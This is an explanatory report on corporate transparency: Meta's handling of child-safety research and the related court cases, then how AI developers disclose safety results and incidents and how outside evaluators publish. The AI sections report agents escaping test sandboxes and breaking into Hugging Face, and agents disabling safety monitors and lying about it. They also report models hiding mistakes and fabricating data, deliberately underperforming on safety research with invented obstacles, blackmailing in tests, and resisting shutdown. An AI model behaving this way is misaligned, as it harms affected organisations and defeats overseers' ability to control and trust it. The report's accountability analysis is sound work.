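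In an early survey, Sattizahn found that 44 per cent of headset users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39 per cent reported, but 14 per cent reported physical sexual advances. Sattizahn says that harm in virtual reality caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. Meta then removed all questions about emotional or psychological harm from his research. When he objected, he says, one of its lawyers replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it."

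He also alleges that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm, so that the company could claim not to know about them. Savage says Meta told her not to investigate what kinds of harm children were experiencing. She had heard repeatedly from teenagers and parents about bullying and sexual solicitation, but she couldn't tell the senators how common they were because Meta had not let her find out.

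The most specific allegation concerns a 2023 interview in Germany, in which a teenager told researchers that someone in Horizon Worlds had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn told the Washington Post that a manager later ordered the recording and notes deleted, and Meta's internal report left out the teenager's claim, according to Shafaq News' *Meta accused of curbing child-safety research in VR* (2025).

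Meta called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline. It has also said that the whistleblowers "stitched together" examples to fit a false narrative, that it never had a blanket ban on research about children under 13, and that its lawyers do not edit results. A spokeswoman said of the deletion that privacy rules require a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without verified parental consent. Sattizahn says that the team did not interview the younger boy or collect anything that identified him, and that the boy's mother had consented.

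Meta may have been right to delete the recording if it contained the boy's personal data, but it could still have reported that a child under ten had received sexual propositions. The six researchers have backed their allegations with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, but Meta disputes what those documents show.

### The lawyers' advice

Judge Yvonne Williams examined similar evidence in a lawsuit by the District of Columbia against Meta. The company had handed over four documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, then claimed they were privileged and tried to take them back. D.C. Superior Court's October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes two in which researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government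 investigators could use those parts. Another document recorded lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits.

Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine. Williams ruled that Meta could not keep them secret, because privilege does not protect advice that a client uses to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. But she found only probable cause to believe this had happened, and said the question of whether it had was not before her.

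A Meta spokesperson called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. The company also said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if that is true, it would not rule out lawyers blocking studies before they produced any findings.

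The District of Columbia's appeals court declined to overturn the order in July 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). It held only that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", which does not mean it agreed with her. In January, a federal judge in California had decided that the crime-fraud exception did not cover certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, 2026).

### The verdicts of 2026

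New Mexico accused Meta of endangering children and misleading the public about the danger. The state's case relied on internal documents and former employees. On 24 March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the jurors concluded Meta had known it was damaging children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms.

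In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly for treating young people, and to make changes such as handling reports of child abuse better. But he held that federal law and the First Amendment prevented him from ordering changes to Meta's algorithm or to endless scrolling, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta said it would appeal. In a separate case in October, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026).

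The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. A day after the New Mexico verdict, a jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict, and Meta filed a notice of appeal in July. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

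Internal research is also central to a federal lawsuit by 29 states. In 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Congress that he did not believe the research suggested the company's products were addictive. A 2019 presentation of an Instagram study had said that "addiction is common on IG". Meta argued that such denials could not be false, because the standard psychiatric manuals do not list social media addiction as a disorder. It also argued that the science was too uncertain for the speakers to have known that its products were addictive.

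In June 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's request to end that case without a trial. Her *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) cites the 2019 study among the evidence on which a jury could find the denials untrue, though she did not decide whether they were. Some of the other documents she cites are employees' opinions, and people at Meta, like outside scientists, used "addictive" and "problematic" interchangeably. But Zuckerberg agreed under questioning that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. The first four states' claims were due to go to trial in August.

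### When research becomes evidence

Lawyers have reason to be wary of research like Meta's. To show that executives lied, the states need to prove what those executives knew, and the company's own studies are the best evidence of that. Without those studies, Meta could argue much more easily that nobody knew. Children's privacy law creates a similar incentive. Savage says Meta would have to remove under-age users if it acknowledged them, so it avoided collecting the data that would identify them.

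If Meta loses its appeals in New Mexico, it will owe $942 million, which is less than six days of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion. But Kaley's case could influence thousands of similar ones. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won as much as she did, the defendants would owe $12 billion. A Delaware court has also ruled that Meta's insurers do not have to cover such damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As L.A. jury deliberates, another social media lawsuit ends in $375 million* (2026).

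A company that avoids research can still lose in court, because a negligence case like Kaley's can depend on what a careful company should have known. In their brief, the school districts accuse Snap, the owner of Snapchat, of "willful blindness". Efforts to avoid knowledge can also leave records, as with Project Mercury and the four documents in Washington. A small effect on mood, published in 2020 with proper warnings, would probably have hurt Meta less than the same result did when it emerged from a lawsuit.

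A company also needs some of this research to run its business. A 2023 Instagram presentation reported that 56 per cent of the teenagers surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram, which matters to a company that earns its money from advertising. Studies of harms that don't drive users away, or of children who aren't allowed on the platform, have no such commercial value.

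Court rulings that expose lawyers' advice could make the problem worse. Business groups argue in the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that Williams's approach threatens the confidentiality of routine advice on limiting legal risk. A company that cannot discuss a study's risks with its lawyers in private may decide not to run the study. But if that advice always stays secret, a company can have its lawyers remove the damaging parts of a study without anyone outside finding out.

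Outside researchers could study harm without protecting the company, but they need its data. In January 2024, two days before Zuckerberg testified to the Senate, Meta and the Center for Open Science announced a programme to give researchers some Instagram data for studying well-being. It uses Registered Reports, so Meta can't block a study because the result is bad. But Sattizahn points out that the company still decides how to answer each request for data, and does not share the posts or messages that users saw. A researcher could find, for example, that heavy users were unhappier, but be unable to tell whether anything they saw on Instagram was the reason.

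## What AI developers publish of their own safety evaluations

Unlike Meta, which kept its studies of users to itself, the largest AI developers regularly publish some unfavourable findings about their own products, mainly in system cards. These documents, also called model cards, normally come out when a model does. They are more candid than anything the tobacco or asbestos companies released, but the developer decides whether to publish a card, when to publish it and what to include.

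### What a system card contains

Researchers at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a short, standard description of a model's performance and limits. For the most capable models, it has grown into a long report. Some of the tests it covers measure dangerous capabilities, such as how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. Others check for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users or going beyond instructions. The developer also reports how well the model's safeguards withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around them.

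OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol includes several adverse results, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. Their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, so OpenAI adjusted which requests they refuse. In some tests the new Astra was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes its good results less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

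No outside editor checks whether such a list is complete. The developer chooses the tests, the version it tests, the older model it compares with and the wording of the conclusions. Readers can compare a card with the developer's safety framework, a policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do about them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" are so vague that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has followed its framework. The scores rate the written frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, and a young industry would probably score badly against aviation in any case.

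Model cards for less prominent models are less detailed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models publicly. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had safety-specific fields. Many of those fields held only a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without naming a test or a failure. How much a card covered depended on which company wrote it and had almost nothing to do with how often the model was downloaded.

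### Late and missing results

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a model without a model card. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro from 25 March but published no card until 16 April. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model's safety, but considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April, and a spokesman said it would not get a card because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no card until 20 August.

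OpenAI's reason is the best of these, since it had already tested and released more capable models. But developers choose which models to label "frontier" or "experimental", much as DuPont chose its own threshold for a normal liver test. Google and xAI had results while the public was already using their models, so they delayed disclosure, not testing. Three to six weeks is a long delay in this business. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, a Chinese model released on 17 October 2026, became the most-used model on the platform OpenRouter within a week, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

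Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index rates how much developers disclose about their models and business. The average score in the newest edition, from December 2025, was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the criteria and the list of companies had also changed. Much of the index covers topics other than safety tests. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, faults the company for not making clear which training data it collected from the web itself and which it took from existing collections. A low score therefore shows that a company is secretive, but not necessarily that it has a bad safety result to hide.

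SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, 31 of them (3.6 per cent) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813, which leaves 13 with some disclosure but no result that met its standard.

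Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive conclusion on matters such as harmful output, privacy or jailbreaks. SemiAnalysis did not count a statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety. It also did not count a flagship model's result towards its other versions, so a developer that tested one flagship thoroughly and released nine smaller versions would score only one in ten. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety.

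It also warned that failing to find a result does not prove that no test was run. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, likewise stresses that the report measures public disclosure, not private testing. Some of these companies do test their models. DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. Under Dye's model, this should make silence more suspicious, but readers don't know which models DeepSeek tested, so they can't hold its silence about any one model against it.

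SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies, so its count can't show that Chinese developers are more secretive. SemiAnalysis did find that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. American companies have published model cards covering these subjects for some of their major releases.

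### Reporting the best of many scores

A developer can also mislead readers by publishing a genuine score and leaving out the others it obtained. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena (renamed Arena in 2026), a website that scores models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The researchers found that a few large companies could test many private variants and then publish the score of whichever one they chose. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised.

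Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that each score is the true quality plus a random error from a bell curve. The chance that all 27 errors are below *z* standard errors is Φ(*z*)²⁷, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a single error is. The largest error therefore has a median of about 1.95 standard errors and a mean of about 2.0. If the standard error is 5 points and the company publishes only the best score, that score will be about 10 points too high on average, even if no one tampers with the votes.

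LMArena replied that it had tried to honour every company's requests for tests, and that companies that asked for fewer had not been treated unfairly. It also said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and it objected, fairly, to the assumption that the variants are equally good. If the variants' true quality varies as much as the errors in their scores do, the highest-scoring of 27 will score about 14 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. The other half will disappear if the site scores the winner again using only new votes.

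Reporting only the best of many safety scores would distort the result in the same way, though the study concerns popularity and doesn't show that any developer has done this. Suppose a developer gives a model 500 harmful requests and the model wrongly complies with 10 per cent of such requests in the long run. One such test has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the developer tests 27 equally safe versions and reports the best score, readers will see a failure rate of about 7.3 per cent. They could allow for this if the card stated how many versions the developer had tried, and the developer could avoid the problem by testing the chosen version again on new requests.

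### When models reached real systems

Developers publish system cards when they release models, so an accident with an unreleased model has no obvious place in one. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

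OpenAI's technical report gives the dates of the attack and the date when the company traced it to its own agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. In a letter, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) dates the company's first public admission to 21 July. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The table lists these cases with others from the same year. "By" marks the latest date on which the developer could have learned of an incident.

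| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file to the internet in order to cite it | October 2025 | By 16 September 2026 | OpenAI, 16 September |
| OpenAI agents share a workbook through a public website | April 2026 | By 16 September | OpenAI, 16 September |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
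| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents use US government websites in unintended ways | Summer 2026 | By 25 September | OpenAI, 25 September |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | Before September 2026 | By 5 September | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | By September 2026 | Unclear | Australian government, September |

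Developers disclosed four of these incidents first. In the other three, the news came from the victim, a government or outside researchers.

OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack a week after it ended, and told the public a day later. Almost all of the delay therefore came from late discovery, not withholding. But developers decide how closely to monitor their own tests, and those that monitor less will have less to report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in a lawsuit filed in November that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court has tested the claim.

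OpenAI seems to have disclosed the wiki case late. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers used the site's edit history to reconstruct deleted pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A day after they published, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

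OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had treated misalignment, when a model departs from what its developers or users want, largely as a research question to be covered in publications such as system cards. It added that it had reported early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways. Its explanation is about how it classified such episodes, not when it found them, which suggests that it knew about the wiki before the researchers published.

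For most of the other cases, these dates don't show whether the developer discovered the incident late or disclosed it late. The longest gap is eleven months, for the file that a model uploaded in October 2025. OpenAI described that case as one of several it had observed in the last six months. Perhaps it found the upload while searching old records, or perhaps it meant six months only loosely. Each report would settle the question if it included the date when someone at the company first noticed the incident. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

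### OpenAI's reports on misalignment

The file upload was one of six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The company conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to IANS's *OpenAI to publish reports on unauthorised AI behaviour as models hide mistakes*.

*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the other five. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found these instructions in 27 summaries. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data. Another model searched public code for passwords that let software use online services, and made up earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Models also used an internal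 OpenAI file store to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. Finally, agents told to use only local files put a workbook on public websites so that other agents could fetch it.

Under the framework, any employee can report a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, go on a slower track. According to the Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have been on this track. OpenAI may therefore take longest to publish the incidents that matter most to outsiders, although it says it may issue a notice before it finishes investigating. An employee who disagrees with a decision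 not to publish can appeal only to OpenAI's senior leaders.

OpenAI has added to the first six reports. On 20 October it disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes both. On 3 October an employee told an agent not to send any messages about a task, and the agent used this as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. On 6 October an agent removed a monitoring system while moving a program, then falsely denied it. Both cases became public within 12 business days, the limit for a minor investigation. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI published them while admitting that it had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

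Another report was worse for OpenAI because it concerned a model on sale and the research meant to make such models safe. OpenAI's researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when they gave it safety tasks. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as improving capabilities. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the finding that Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the capabilities description. In most of the suspicious sessions the researchers had noticed, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors missed the problem.

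OpenAI has no evidence that Astra did this strategically. One of its researchers suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse them openly. According to Inc. Russia, the first complaints came in late August, just before OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. A few complaints weren't enough to draw conclusions from, and the company was right to run a proper test first. But customers who used Astra for safety research in the meantime had no warning that its reports of obstacles might be false.

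A News reports that OpenAI called the six cases an initial set, not a full account of known issues. The company also warned that individual cases are not evidence of how often its models misbehave. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much remains unpublished. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. Axios, as cited by Mother Jones, reported tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of them unpublished and not known to have caused tangible harm.

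The two figures probably count different things, and many of the tens of thousands may be trivial. OpenAI has also notified dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems, according to Inc. Russia's account of the lawsuit. Those organisations had the most urgent need to know, but private notices don't help other companies decide whether to give the same kind of agent access to their own systems.

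If a developer cancels a model after a bad result, there may be no card to report it in. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems says that the model did not quite meet the standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done. The company said this on the day the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Readers learned in general terms which tests the model had failed, but such a statement contains far less than a card.

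Developers also use unreleased models to write code and build the models that succeed them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how these models score on tests of misalignment, how long they work without human direction and how much of their work a person reviews.

### Details that could help attackers

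A full account of a successful jailbreak tells readers how to repeat it, so developers have a good reason to withhold the method, but testers can still publish their findings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models against known attacks. It reports how often the models gave unsafe answers with and without the attacks, and which broad types of attack worked best. The exact prompts, templates and code are available only to authorised auditors and trusted researchers. Readers learn that role-play prompts are among the most effective, which helps an attacker very little because some of the attacks came from published papers.

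One drawback of this approach is that ordinary readers have to trust the figures. It also works less well if the finding is useful to an attacker. Anyone who reads that a monitor misses a certain kind of message learns what to send, and even a summary may reveal too much until the company has fixed the monitor. Charnock and colleagues add that misaligned models might use such information to evade safeguards. They would publish short or redacted summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. Some facts could also go to auditors first and to the public after a short delay.

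OpenAI says that security, legal duties and its obligations to affected organisations can delay the details of an incident. Delay is reasonable while another company is still vulnerable, but that doesn't justify withholding the date of the incident, the date the developer found out, the kind of system involved or the number of similar cases. OpenAI's own reports show that a developer can describe an incident without revealing sensitive details. For example, OpenAI reported that a model had searched for exposed passwords and used one without permission, which readers could understand without seeing the password.

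### Bad headlines for candid companies

A developer that publishes bad news can expect worse press than one that says nothing. In May 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave AI models access to the e-mails of a fictional man who planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the headline "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", and notes that most coverage did not stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the study as proof that it is easy to steer a model into a headline-grabbing result.

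Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, replied that they had said up front, whenever they discussed the test, that it was artificial. But the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, said they had looked for the most shocking demonstration they could find, to educate people about the risk. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute also criticised many studies of this type for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Some of the bad press was therefore a response to the test's design, not only to Anthropic's candour in publishing it.

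OpenAI's voluntary reports had a similar reception. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) appeared the day after they were published. When California sued, OpenAI complained that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major developer had identified. The state does use the company's admissions against it, but the lawsuit centres on the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already reported. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replies that it has investigated openly and published a detailed technical report as well as an independent one.

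Staying silent can also hurt a developer. Outside researchers exposed the wiki episode on a Friday, and by the following Wednesday Blumenthal had written to OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that the agents' campaign was larger than the company had disclosed. He might have written an equally angry letter if OpenAI had announced the episode itself, but he could not have accused it of keeping quiet. Candour also wins some credit from specialists. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model that had misbehaved on long tasks and for describing the problem in detail, though he sharply criticised its plan to rely on monitoring.

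Disclosing incidents hurts a company most if the public assumes that companies reporting none have had none. OpenAI has asked other developers and regulators to agree on common disclosure standards, which would help readers and also keep OpenAI from looking worse than rivals that report less. Its framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover these incidents.

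SemiAnalysis's count brought the Chinese developers some bad press, but as a group and for publishing too little, not for anything a particular model had done. When outsiders run their own tests, the bad press can be about a single company's model. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through the interface that any customer can use, without money or special access from the company. It found that the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2 per cent when told to allow it. DeepSeek got a headline about safety gaps even though it had not published the finding. Fangcun could not have run these tests on a model that DeepSeek used only internally.

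## Outside evaluators of AI models and the right to publish

Fangcun AI could publish whatever it found about DeepSeek's model because it needed nothing from DeepSeek. An evaluator who wants to study a developer's unreleased model, or how the developer supervises the models it uses internally, needs an invitation. The developer can then set terms for what the evaluator may publish. The terms of several such agreements became public in 2026, and they differ widely in how easily the developer could prevent a bad result from being published.

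### Why evaluators depend on developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, took part in most of these arrangements. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without company involvement, but tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with their developers. An evaluator working with a developer can get access to a model before its release, read its raw written reasoning and ask how the developer's staff use and monitor it.

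METR depends on developers for this access more than for money. It accepts free use of their models but takes no payment from them for independent assessments. METR's *Updates* records that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, but donors cannot give it unreleased models. A developer that dislikes a review can stop inviting the evaluator without breaking a contract or giving a reason. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

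Contracts give developers a second form of control. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts, but nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential, so the clause can give the developer much the same veto that asbestos companies held over the Saranac Laboratory's results.

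### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company, asked each for approval to use non-public information, and then wrote a public report on all four. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the terms of this arrangement.

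None of the companies could veto the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their feedback. This improved on earlier agreements, which required METR to submit some reports for approval.

But a company could leave the pilot for any reason before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public. The four named companies evidently stayed, though readers would not know if a fifth had started and left.

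Each company could also redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing passage highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

METR left out some unflattering claims on its own initiative, when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its work relies on strong working relationships with them. Any careful editor would cut a weak, irrelevant claim, so this rule biases the report only if METR was more lenient with weak claims that flattered a company. Readers can't check whether it was. The lack of comparisons was probably a greater loss to readers, because a customer or regulator would want to know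 which company had the worst controls.

The report still included findings unfavourable to the companies. METR concluded that their agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, though not ones that would be hard to shut down.

Evaluators can also review a developer's own report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its published review, METR (2026) discussed what Anthropic had redacted from the public version, criticised the reasoning in several places and warned that the company's tests might have missed some misbehaviour. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". An evaluator that depends on a developer can therefore disagree with it in public, at least when the evaluator accepts the developer's main conclusion.

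### Two investigations at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to study what its agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that they could freely describe the scope and general terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

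OpenAI said it made the redactions to protect intellectual property. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 to be published, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures, some context on how the main model was trained and used, and part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself.

The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Readers can't judge these changes because, unlike redactions, they don't leave a gap in the text. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting researchers after future incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

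OpenAI let the investigators publish some very damaging findings, including that about 700 of its agents had joined the attack. It also responded to their complaints about limited access by extending their visit from two days to six and giving them a much fuller set of records.

The scope of the investigation probably kept more from the public than the redactions did. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. There were therefore no findings on these subjects to redact.

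A separate exercise that began on 21 July had stricter terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently tell readers that it had done so. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

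### The autumn negotiations

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

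Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply flatly contradicts the Reuters account. One of Reuters's sources said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October.

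A week later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access, according to a second Reuters report. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. Those in the third have similar publication rights and roughly the same access as an employee.

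METR is in the third tier, and six of its staff have company computers and desks. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's own practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question these without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Some secrecy is easy to defend on this subject, but Anthropic's right of approval covers the whole review, not only the dangerous details. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy, though it may not act on it.

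Even METR can't see customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information. Businesses normally withhold privileged information, but lawyers for tobacco companies used privilege to hide research, and a judge found probable cause to believe that Meta had misused legal advice in a similar way. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has done this, though an evaluator who can't see privileged files would struggle to detect it.

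On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

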